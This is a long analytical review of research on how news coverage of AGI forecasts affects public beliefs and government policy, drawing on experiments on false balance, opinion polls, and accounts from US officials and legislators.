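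In every experiment, the debate made participants less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to have it, and a five-to-one majority of supporters did not reduce this effect. Only one guest from each side spoke in the first two experiments, so the researchers let all six speak in the third, but that didn't help. In each of the last two experiments, at least 80% of participants could say how many supporters had taken part, and slightly more could say how many opponents had, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The supporters all worked for the same agency, so viewers may have treated them as a single source. However, Schmid and colleagues cite other research in which several sources persuaded people more than one did, even when they all relied on the same original source.

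Two other approaches worked better. The damage was smaller when a supporter answered the opponent's arguments instead of staying silent. Participants who read a short warning about false balance before the debate were also more willing to have the vaccine, and more confident in it, than those who did not. The effect was small, and in one of the two experiments that tested the warning, it did not significantly improve participants' general attitude to vaccination. The warning did not describe the debate itself as falsely balanced, so viewers had to judge that for themselves.

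All these remedies are harder to apply to AGI. In the vaccine and climate experiments, the researchers knew which side had the evidence, so they could measure success by whether people moved towards it. A general warning about false balance before Barfield's story might lead some readers to discount the companies and others to discount the academics, and nobody could yet say which group's judgement had improved. The researchers also didn't ask participants to estimate a date, so the experiments don't show whether readers would understand a sentence about the spread of expert forecasts as easily as "97% of scientists agree".

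Barfield's story already contained a weight-of-evidence statement, because he wrote that most academics in the field appeared to support LeCun and gave the AAAI figure. But the figure came soon after Amodei's remark about 2026, so readers could easily have mistaken it for a judgment on that date, as they could in Metz's article. If a single figure can change people's views as much as the 97% statement did, a figure about a different question from the story's could presumably mislead them just as much.

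## Does the coverage change what the public believes?

A news story about AGI could change at least three things: when readers expect AGI, how much they worry about it, and what they think governments should do. Someone can become more worried without expecting AGI any sooner, or expect it soon without wanting a new law, so evidence of one change is weak evidence of the others. Koehler's experiments were about what people think experts believe, not what people expect from AI themselves.

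### What people expect

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and anyone who said yes then chose the period in which they expected it. Only 28.4% thought that computers or robots would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, which the researchers treated as AGI. Slightly more, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The table shows four of the six developments.

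| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |

Most of the Swedes in Fors Connolly and colleagues' study said AGI would never arrive, and nearly half of those who did expect it thought it would come within ten years. Hardly any thought it was more than 20 years away, so the main division was between people who expected AGI fairly soon and people who didn't expect it at all. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their abstract that Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years".

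The "never" group probably includes many people who were less certain than that. The survey offered only "will" and "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance of AGI would reasonably have chosen "will not". The question was also about "all types of jobs", much like the question about occupations that produced the 2116 date in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made people more sceptical. The wording may also explain why more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AGI, since a machine could outwit everyone without being able to do every type of job.

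Americans seemed to expect AGI much sooner. The Sentience Institute, which tracks American opinion about AI and its moral status, asked in 2023 how many years it would take to create three kinds of AI. The median answers were two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Taken literally, these answers mean the typical American expected AGI by 2025 and superintelligence by 2028, earlier than almost any expert group at the time.

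But the institute did not define these terms. People who put AGI three years before human-level AI can't have had the usual meaning in mind, and may have been thinking of something like a better ChatGPT. The medians may also leave out the biggest sceptics. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the research paper on these surveys, reports that respondents could also say that a given kind of AI already existed or never would. For a similar question about sentient AI, the researchers took the median only among people who expected it in the future. If they did the same here, the American medians exclude people who answered "never", which is the answer most Swedes gave.

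The two surveys mostly show that questions that leave terms undefined, or allow only two answers, can easily produce opposite impressions of public opinion. They therefore can't show that Americans and Swedes disagree, or that American newspapers have made their readers more excitable.

Recent polls have asked about the pace and dangers of AI instead of dates. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

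In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 49% thought AI development was too fast, 15 points lower than in the 2026 poll. Most of this apparent rise could come from how the pollsters handled people who weren't sure. In the 2023 survey 19% of respondents were uncertain, while the answers in the 2026 poll left almost no room for uncertainty. Among those who gave an opinion in 2023, about 60% said "too fast".

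Other polls are better evidence that worry has grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a September poll in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

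None of these results shows when Americans now expect AGI, or what made them worry. Coverage of AI's dangers may have contributed to the worry, but people had also been using AI themselves, and the heads of AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown. A poll can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the events it reports, but an experiment that randomly assigns what people read can.

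### Does an earlier date worry people more?

The Sentience Institute argued that policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether forecasting earlier dates for AGI increases that support, in a study published in *The Journal of Politics*. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives their abstract.

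In March 2024 Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, one in 2030, and one in 2060. The fourth group, a control, received no date.

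Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The results differed for dates, worry and policy:

- **Dates:** Participants' own predictions hardly changed. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the study, mentions a shift towards somewhat earlier automation, but Menon and Zhang concluded that people do not "dramatically revise their expectations".
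- **Worry:** Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs than later ones. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a prediction, these participants were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was.
- **Policy:** Neither the particular date nor reading a prediction at all changed support for the policies.

Reading that AI might take people's jobs therefore raised concern a little, but whether the predicted date was two or thirty-six years away made little difference. The press release describes this result inconsistently, saying first that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 prediction significantly raised worry about job loss. The abstract doesn't support the claim that earlier dates generally raise worry, or a headline saying that they frighten people.

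A headline that distant dates frighten people more would also go too far. Only the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group, but this doesn't mean that the three groups differed significantly from one another. One group can fall just above the significance threshold and another just below it.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people tend to think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. A threat two years away might therefore be expected to feel more real than one a generation away, but their results didn't fit this. Menon and Zhang suggested that participants may have found 2060 more believable than claims of imminent disruption, and that Americans' beliefs about automation are hard to change.

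Another possibility, suggested by the Sentience Institute's figures, is that many Americans already expected human-level AI by about 2028, so a prediction of 2026 or 2030 was not news to them. This would not explain why a prediction of 2060 raised worry, since such a late date should have reassured them. Being reminded of the subject may have mattered more than the date.

The lack of a clear effect also doesn't mean that the effect was zero. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly divided, a gap of up to five or six percentage points between two groups of that size could easily arise by chance. Menon and Zhang could have detected a large change in support for a basic income, but they would probably have missed a change of two points, which could still matter in a close vote.

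Other studies of the effect of nearness have had mixed results. Choi found in 2023 that people saw more risk in AI, but no more benefit, when its effects were described as near rather than distant. Menon and Zhang note that their results agree with a larger body of research in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

Their experiment also differed from following AGI in the news for years. Participants read one short text once, and the researchers did not follow them over time. The text was about losing jobs, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an early date for AI that cures diseases or escapes human control. The text gave a single year instead of a range and included no expert who disputed it. Menon and Zhang suggested that a forecast's credibility might explain the 2060 result, but they did not test how much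 credibility affects people's reactions. A prediction of transformative AI within two years may also sound more plausible in late 2026 than it did in March 2024.

### Articles that do change opinions

Readers respond more strongly to articles that describe what AI will do to their lives. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as more accurate diagnoses and lessons adapted to each child. A third group instead read an article of similar length on AI's risks in the same areas, including the possibility that students would stop learning to write.

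The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from that of the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |
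| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks had the larger effect on every question. It also reduced trust in science's ability to solve problems, while the article on benefits did not increase that trust. If news coverage works the same way, equal amounts of coverage of risks and benefits would not cancel each other out. But the researchers didn't show anyone both articles, so they couldn't test this.

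Unlike Menon and Zhang's texts, the article on risks changed support for policy, but only by about a fifth of a point. The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Menon and Zhang changed only the date of the threat, while the *Science Communication* study changed the overall portrayal of AI and gave no date for AGI. The policy question in the *Science Communication* study was also easier to agree with, because people can call regulation important without supporting a particular law, whereas a basic income is expensive and already divides people politically.

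Answers to policy questions can depend heavily on wording. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the support must come from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given.

The length of the articles probably mattered too. Bingaman and colleagues tested single-sentence messages in 2021 and found that support for AI development was 58% among people who read no message, 59% after a positive message and 55% after a negative one. Most people read more headlines than whole articles, so these smaller effects may be closer to the effect of glancing at a headline.

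The *Science Communication* researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This makes sense for measuring how an article affects people who read it, but the public also includes people who skip stories. The control group had no article to read, so the rule may have left more patient people in the other two groups, which could explain some of the difference between them and the control group. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether their opinions lasted until the next day or would have survived an article that argued the opposite.

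### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of AGI coverage often say that stories about human extinction divert attention from existing harms, such as biased software and fake videos. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third experiments included only Americans, and the second included equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

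Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The effect was less certain when participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale. If the critics were right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms, but the results for those harms were less consistent.

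| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, from 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Their likelihood within ten years, from 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they occur, from 1 to 10 | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The first test of capability was in the first experiment, and the other two were in the second. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four of them would be expected to look significant even if none were true, so the table shows significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

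The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and critics could fairly cite it, but the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a slight change in the opposite direction. Every other result was positive or close to zero, so people who read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI in general.

Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophes include human extinction. Perhaps people who consider extinction far-fetched don't think much about how bad it would be. In the Quinnipiac University Poll release of September 2026, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, similarly said Americans had significant concerns about AI threatening humans but were much more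 worried about people using it to harm others.

These ratings measure what each person believes, and a participant could rate both kinds of danger as serious. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for hearings, so attention to one danger can displace attention to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects which problems institutions fund or regulators pay attention to. Editors and officials could turn their attention away from biased software even if readers still cared about it.

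In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages are about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages rather than a neutral account of the risks. Their idea of closeness also differs from Menon and Zhang's. A harm can feel close because it would happen to the reader's own family, even if nobody knows when.

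### What people learn from everyday news

Participants in experiments have to read what they are given, but people at home choose their news, skip much of it and forget some of the rest. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed people in the Netherlands through most of 2023 to see whether their usual news affected their views of ChatGPT.

The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news websites, and used software to judge whether each sentence about it was positive, negative or neutral. They also asked a panel of Dutch adults how often they used each outlet, whether they had heard of ChatGPT, and what they thought it would do to society. They estimated how much coverage each person had seen by combining that person's habits with what each outlet had published in the four weeks before a survey.

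People did learn from the news that ChatGPT existed. The share of participants who had heard of it rose from 56% at the start of the year to 88% by the autumn. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the researchers estimated that 54% of people with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. These estimates adjust for age, education, interest in technology and several other differences.

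But the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. People whose usual outlets covered it more negatively did not become more negative themselves, and people who saw stronger language about it did not come to expect it to affect society more. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT would make society worse) to 7 (it would make society better), the average answer was 3.58 in the first of these surveys and 3.59 in the last.

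This looks like agenda-setting without persuasion. But the study is weaker evidence against media influence than it may seem. Dubèl and colleagues knew which outlets people said they used, not which articles they read, and errors in such a measure tend to hide real effects. Their software may also have missed subtler ways articles made ChatGPT seem powerful or trivial. Finally, the tone of the coverage stayed fairly stable, and neither the press nor the public panicked, so the researchers couldn't learn what effect a wave of alarming stories would have had.

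The evidence is also correlational. The researchers measured coverage before opinion and allowed for each person's earlier views, so they are less likely to have mistaken people's choice of newspaper for its effect. They still couldn't rule out every other difference between readers of De Telegraaf and readers of NRC. The result about awareness has the same weakness, because someone who reads a lot of news may also have colleagues who talk about ChatGPT.

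Many people saw superintelligent machines in films long before they read about them in the news. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers both sources and applies cultivation theory, which holds that people who spend a lot of time with media gradually come to see the world as the media portray it. Researchers in this tradition usually distinguish estimates of facts, such as how common crime is, from attitudes, such as how far to trust strangers. For AGI, the equivalents would be when people expect it to arrive and whether they fear it.

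Lim and colleagues describe "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment. If the two do affect people differently, someone could get an expected date for AGI from the news and a dread of it from science fiction, and a newspaper that corrected the date might not reduce the dread. Cultivation researchers usually look for correlations between media use and beliefs, but these can also arise because beliefs affect what people read and watch. Someone who already thinks AGI is near has good reason to read more about it, and someone who fears it may enjoy films in which it goes wrong.

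### An executive's forecast against a scientist's rebuttal

No published experiment appears to have tested how a story like Barfield's affects readers' own forecasts. Menon and Zhang gave people dates attributed to experts in general, without a rebuttal. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger described, and the *Science Communication* researchers showed each person only one side. Koehler used opposing expert comments, but they were about films and economic policy, and the experts had no commercial interest in what they said.

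An experiment to test whether the coverage changes readers' beliefs would not be hard to run. One group could read an executive's forecast that AGI will arrive within three years, a second could read a scientist's reply that it is decades away, and a third could read both. A fourth could read both along with the range of forecasts from a survey. Everyone would then read the same definition of AGI, estimate the chance that it arrives by each of several dates, and answer separate questions about worry and policy. Telling half of each group about the executive's financial interest would show whether readers take it into account.

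The result is hard to guess from the existing evidence. Readers might settle somewhere between the two dates, as Koehler's work on false balance suggests, or keep the date they started with, as most of Menon and Zhang's participants seem to have done. They might also trust the executive more because he can see inside his company, or less because he has a financial interest. If half the readers moved towards the executive's date and the other half moved away, the two reactions could cancel out in the average.

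## Do news reports of AGI forecasts influence policy?

Even if an earlier date for AGI leaves most readers unmoved, it might matter to the few people who write laws and budgets. A forecast in the news can affect policy because officials read it, or because voters read it and press officials to act. It can also appear in the news without affecting anything, if AI companies and researchers have already briefed the officials and journalists are only reporting what the government has heard. In all three cases, stories about AGI may come before a new policy, so the order of events can't show which of them happened. Other evidence could:

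| How a forecast reaches policy | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Officials read the coverage | Memos or speeches that cite a story, and a decision that changed after officials read it |
| Voters press officials | More calls and letters about AI where people saw more coverage, then different votes by the representatives who received them |
| Companies and researchers brief officials | Meeting records or first-hand accounts showing that officials held the forecast before the press reported it |

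The existing evidence is much thinner. It consists mostly of officials' own accounts, one survey and some speeches.

### How the Biden White House came to expect AGI

Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), and both thought AGI was close. Buchanan said he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear" while working in the White House. He was also hearing from AI companies, which he said seldom lobbied him for a particular policy, apart from asking for more electricity. They told him to "get ready for this", because AI was coming much sooner than the government thought.

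Buchanan attributed his view to the trends rather than to news coverage. In this case a former official influenced the coverage, since Buchanan contacted Klein after leaving office. People from AI companies and government had been telling Klein much the same thing for a couple of months. They had once expected AGI in perhaps five to fifteen years but now expected it in two or three, partly because of what they were seeing at work. An official who heard the podcast could mistake the forecasts of Klein, Buchanan and the companies for independent ones, although Klein was relying on the others and Buchanan had been listening to the companies.

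It is unclear how well officials can check what companies tell them. Buchanan pointed out that the Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear weapons, GPS and the internet, which helped the government understand them, whereas private companies had funded AI. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI for four months, said afterwards that he did not know "tremendously more" about what happens inside the leading labs, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. If Ball's experience is typical, officials may depend on public sources, including the news, more than outsiders assume.

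Buchanan thought the media had exaggerated one story. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, and American share prices fell because DeepSeek seemed to need far less computing power than its US rivals. Buchanan said the White House had followed the company since November 2023 and that its latest model did not change his analysis. He was judging the coverage as a former official, but his reaction suggests news stories matter less on subjects that officials already follow closely.

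The export controls on chips do not seem to depend on AGI being near, although Marcus objected that the policies discussed in the interview do. The Biden administration imposed the first controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, when American newspapers rarely mentioned AGI. Buchanan also defended them on the narrower grounds that AI can help a country break into an adversary's computers and search more satellite images than human analysts can. Those reasons would hold even if AGI were decades away. Marcus was more persuasive in questioning the value of a short lead. He asked whether being six months ahead would bring a lasting advantage or just a modest rise in GDP, and thought rivals would quickly copy whatever the leader did.

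A forecast can persuade officials without leading to a policy. Buchanan expected very capable AI soon, but the White House did not prepare for all its effects. Klein pressed him on what the government should do if AI put many people out of work. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had talked to economists, but that any serious response would need Congress and that they did not expect to face the problem during Biden's term. He called their discussions more of an intellectual exercise than a policy one. More than a year later, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) that no country seemed to have "a thought-out plan" for AI's effects on the workforce.

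### What Vice President Vance had read

In May 2025 the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an episode of Douthat's podcast. Douthat's previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), so he asked Vance how much he worried about AI's dangers. At the end of his answer, Vance said "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he had not listened to Kokotajlo's episode.

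He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published the month before. This is good evidence that the forecast reached a very senior official, but he read the paper itself rather than a news story about it. He may have learned of it from an article such as Kevin Roose's, or an aide may have given it to him.

Vance did not adopt the paper's forecast. He expected AI mostly to make workers more productive. As an example, he said there are more bank tellers today than when the cash machine arrived. He agreed with Douthat that this was a slow pace of change compared with the predictions. He worried more about teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people, and about AI that makes bank accounts insecure or disrupts communications in space.

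Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Supporters of a pause could be discouraged that he turned at once to the race with China, or encouraged that he did not reject the idea.

Judging how *AI 2027* changed Vance's views would require knowing what he thought before he read it. In February 2025 he told an AI summit in Paris that people often respond to new technology by being "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". Three months later he listed several dangers to Douthat, but this is weak evidence that the paper influenced him, because Douthat had asked about dangers and the ones that worried Vance most were not those described in *AI 2027*.

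### Testimony to Congress

Legislators also hear about AGI from people who have worked in the industry. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that AGI is "an entirely serious goal" for AI companies. She was describing what the companies are trying to build, not how soon they might succeed. The journalist Hashim quoted her in *The media reckons with AGI* when he urged other journalists to stop treating AGI as a marketing stunt. In this case, senators heard the claim before Hashim used it to argue for more coverage.

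Hashim also thinks coverage influences policy, and cites climate change as an example. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that human-caused warming was real and potentially catastrophic. Hashim argues that decades of two-sided reporting then led the public and policymakers to take the problem less seriously. If he is right, expert testimony has little effect while the news keeps presenting it as one opinion among others. But he does not separate the effect of the coverage from other reasons for inaction, such as the cost of cutting emissions. He also works for Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, so he has an interest in the idea that more such reporting would help.

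Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recalled that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January 2026. The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Like Vance, Sherman had gone to the original source. His gesture shows that he wanted colleagues to notice the warning, but not whether it affected their votes.

### Voters and local officials

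Most voters are more likely to hear such warnings from the news. In September 2026 the website of a television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried a Scripps News story, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). Its summary said that "people in the artificial intelligence industry" had warned that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The word "researchers" in the headline makes them sound more independent. Some outlets also encourage their audience to act. Crooked Media's podcast episode *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* features Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book that Sherman held up, and its notes include the telephone number of Congress.

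A count of the calls to officials that followed would be evidence of voter pressure. Polls show that large majorities want safety rules for AI, but not that voters are pressing officials for them. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading an earlier date for AGI did not increase support for new policies, so even if voters are pressing officials, the forecast date may not be the reason.

Zhang also worked on *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

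| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The officials' views changed far more than chance would explain, and news coverage of AI grew enormously over the same period. But officials could also try ChatGPT themselves, and by 2023 state legislators were introducing many more bills on AI. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other influences. Their questions covered regulation and AI's effects, not when AGI would arrive, so even if coverage did change the officials' minds, the survey can't show that forecasts contributed. Researchers could get stronger evidence by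 asking officials which outlets they follow and comparing those who saw many AGI stories with those who saw few.

Local officials may be unusually open to what they read, because 52% said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were. Most did not expect to face such decisions within a few years, but their choices can influence policy elsewhere. Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle, whose AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

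Politicians use AI warnings when they speak to voters. In a speech after winning re-election on 3 November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" for digging bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction", Nextgov reported. He used the companies' warnings as a reason to distrust them. Politicians usually say what they expect supporters to applaud, so the speech suggests that Ossoff thought the subject was popular. It does not show that voters had demanded action or that he had a particular law in mind.

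### Are governments acting on dates that researchers reject?

Two weeks after the Buchanan interview, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, asked why policymakers act as if it were. He argued that politicians facing hard problems want to believe in a technology that could solve them, and that companies whose funding depends on the promise of AGI encourage this belief. In his view, the public suffers because governments neglect narrower, more useful goals and put off hard decisions, for instance by accepting AI's growing energy use in the hope that AGI will fix the climate. He also argued that groups with a large stake in the outcome, such as trade unions, have little say in what gets built.

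Salvaggio cited the same AAAI result as Cade Metz to show what researchers believe, but that result is about a method, not a date. The AI Impacts survey, whose forecast reached even odds only by 2047, would have supported his title better. His advice fits more closely with another AAAI result, in which 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

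Salvaggio gave less evidence that policymakers were acting on early dates. He noted that Klein and Buchanan kept changing their definition of AGI, from AI that does basically anything a person can do at a computer to systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs". He wrote that the last description could fit an automated telephone switchboard. This is a fair criticism of their forecast, and Buchanan disliked the term AGI. But Salvaggio did not identify a law or budget that officials would have rejected if they had expected AGI in 2047.

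Marcus thought policy discussions were neglecting the possibility that AGI was not near. When the business professor Ethan Mollick called for leaders to treat AGI as a real possibility in the near future, Marcus answered that they already did, pointing to Buchanan, to Elon Musk's influence in the Trump administration, and to the research centres that Britain and the United States had set up "largely on that premise". But Buchanan described the American centre, the AI Safety Institute, as working on hacking, biological weapons and accidents, which are worth studying no matter when AGI arrives.

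The main reply to Salvaggio is that governments can prepare for AGI without thinking it likely. Hashim accepted that people who expect it soon could be wrong, but thought the consequences would be large enough to take the possibility seriously. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, the physicist Max Tegmark compared AGI to the arrival of aliens, but he said in Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* that people would prepare even if the aliens were 30 years away. The AI Impacts survey also supports this reply, because its combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027. Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated recent progress is another reason not to plan only for the typical researcher's date.

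But a modest chance of AGI doesn't justify every kind of preparation. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2030, but would otherwise be useless. The measure is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is more than 5%. If it cost $10 billion, the chance would have to be more than 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should therefore support the measure at $1 billion and oppose it at $10 billion. So the argument for being prepared applies mostly to cheap measures, and Salvaggio's warning about neglected alternatives mostly to expensive ones.

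### Planning for 2027, for 2047 or for an unknown date

A government that was sure of the date would find some of these decisions easier.

| Planning assumption | Measures that fit it | What goes wrong if it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | Testing before release, better security at AI companies, legal power to stop a dangerous training run, emergency support for people who lose their jobs | Hasty laws designed for today's models may fit later ones badly |
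| AGI arrives in 2047 | Research into other kinds of AI, changes to schools and training, treaties that countries can check | Little of it is ready if AGI comes early |
| The date is unknown | Cheap measures now, and stronger ones that officials draft in advance and use if AI reaches an agreed level | People argue about whether AI has reached that level |

The case for export controls depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. Holding a rival back for two years could matter enormously if AGI is two years away. If it is twenty years away, the rival has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so. Buchanan wanted to use the American lead for safety work and for talks with China, which would make sense only if the lead lasted long enough for both.

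Work on controlling AGI may need to start early even if forecasts put its arrival decades away. Tegmark thinks it could take at least three decades to learn how to control an AI far more capable than people. If so, work on controlling a system that arrives in 2047 should have begun by 2017.

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the third row of the table describes most governments' position. As an example of a measure that takes little work, Buchanan cited the Biden administration's requirement that the few most advanced companies share the results of their safety tests. Some chief executives estimated that this had taken one day of an employee's work. Klein wanted officials to have "some ideas on the shelf" in case AI caused severe unemployment. Such plans take little work to write, and officials could leave them unused if AGI came late or not at all.

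### The argument over pace in late 2026

By November 2026, officials were reading forecasts with much earlier dates. Croxton's article saying that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year" appeared on Defense One and then on Nextgov, which covers technology in the federal government. Croxton reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The "next year" in the headline is closer to the AI Futures Project's new forecasts for 2027. The article was well placed to influence officials, but its publication doesn't show that any acted on it.

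People in the industry also appealed to the government directly. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July 2026 letter on managing the speed of AI development, asked the US government for support. In November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

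David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies have shaped rules to serve themselves, often by hindering smaller competitors. Buchanan had rejected the same charge about the Biden administration's rule on sharing test results, saying that the companies had not known about it in advance and that some were not pleased. Amodei can't use that defence, because he asked for the rules himself. Still, a power to block risky training could be used against Anthropic too. Whether the plan amounts to capture depends on who would run the tests and whether new companies could afford to pass them, not on when AGI arrives.

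People who take very powerful AI seriously want very different things from government. Wiblin interviewed Dean Ball, who thinks that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years but that democratic governments are "sort of meant to be reactive". Mowshowitz reported that Paul Christiano had called for a pause until security and control were much better. Klein described people in or around the Trump administration who wanted to use AI throughout the government.

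| Who | What they expect | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Extraordinarily capable AI within a few years | Limits on China's access to chips, with the time gained going to safety |
| People around the Trump administration, according to Klein | AI that greatly speeds up mental work | Fewer federal rules and procedures, so that the government can adopt AI quickly |
| Ball | Superintelligence within 20 years | A government that mostly responds to problems as they appear |
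| Christiano | Very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months | A pause |
| Amodei | Powerful AI soon | Strict testing and short waits, but no general pause |

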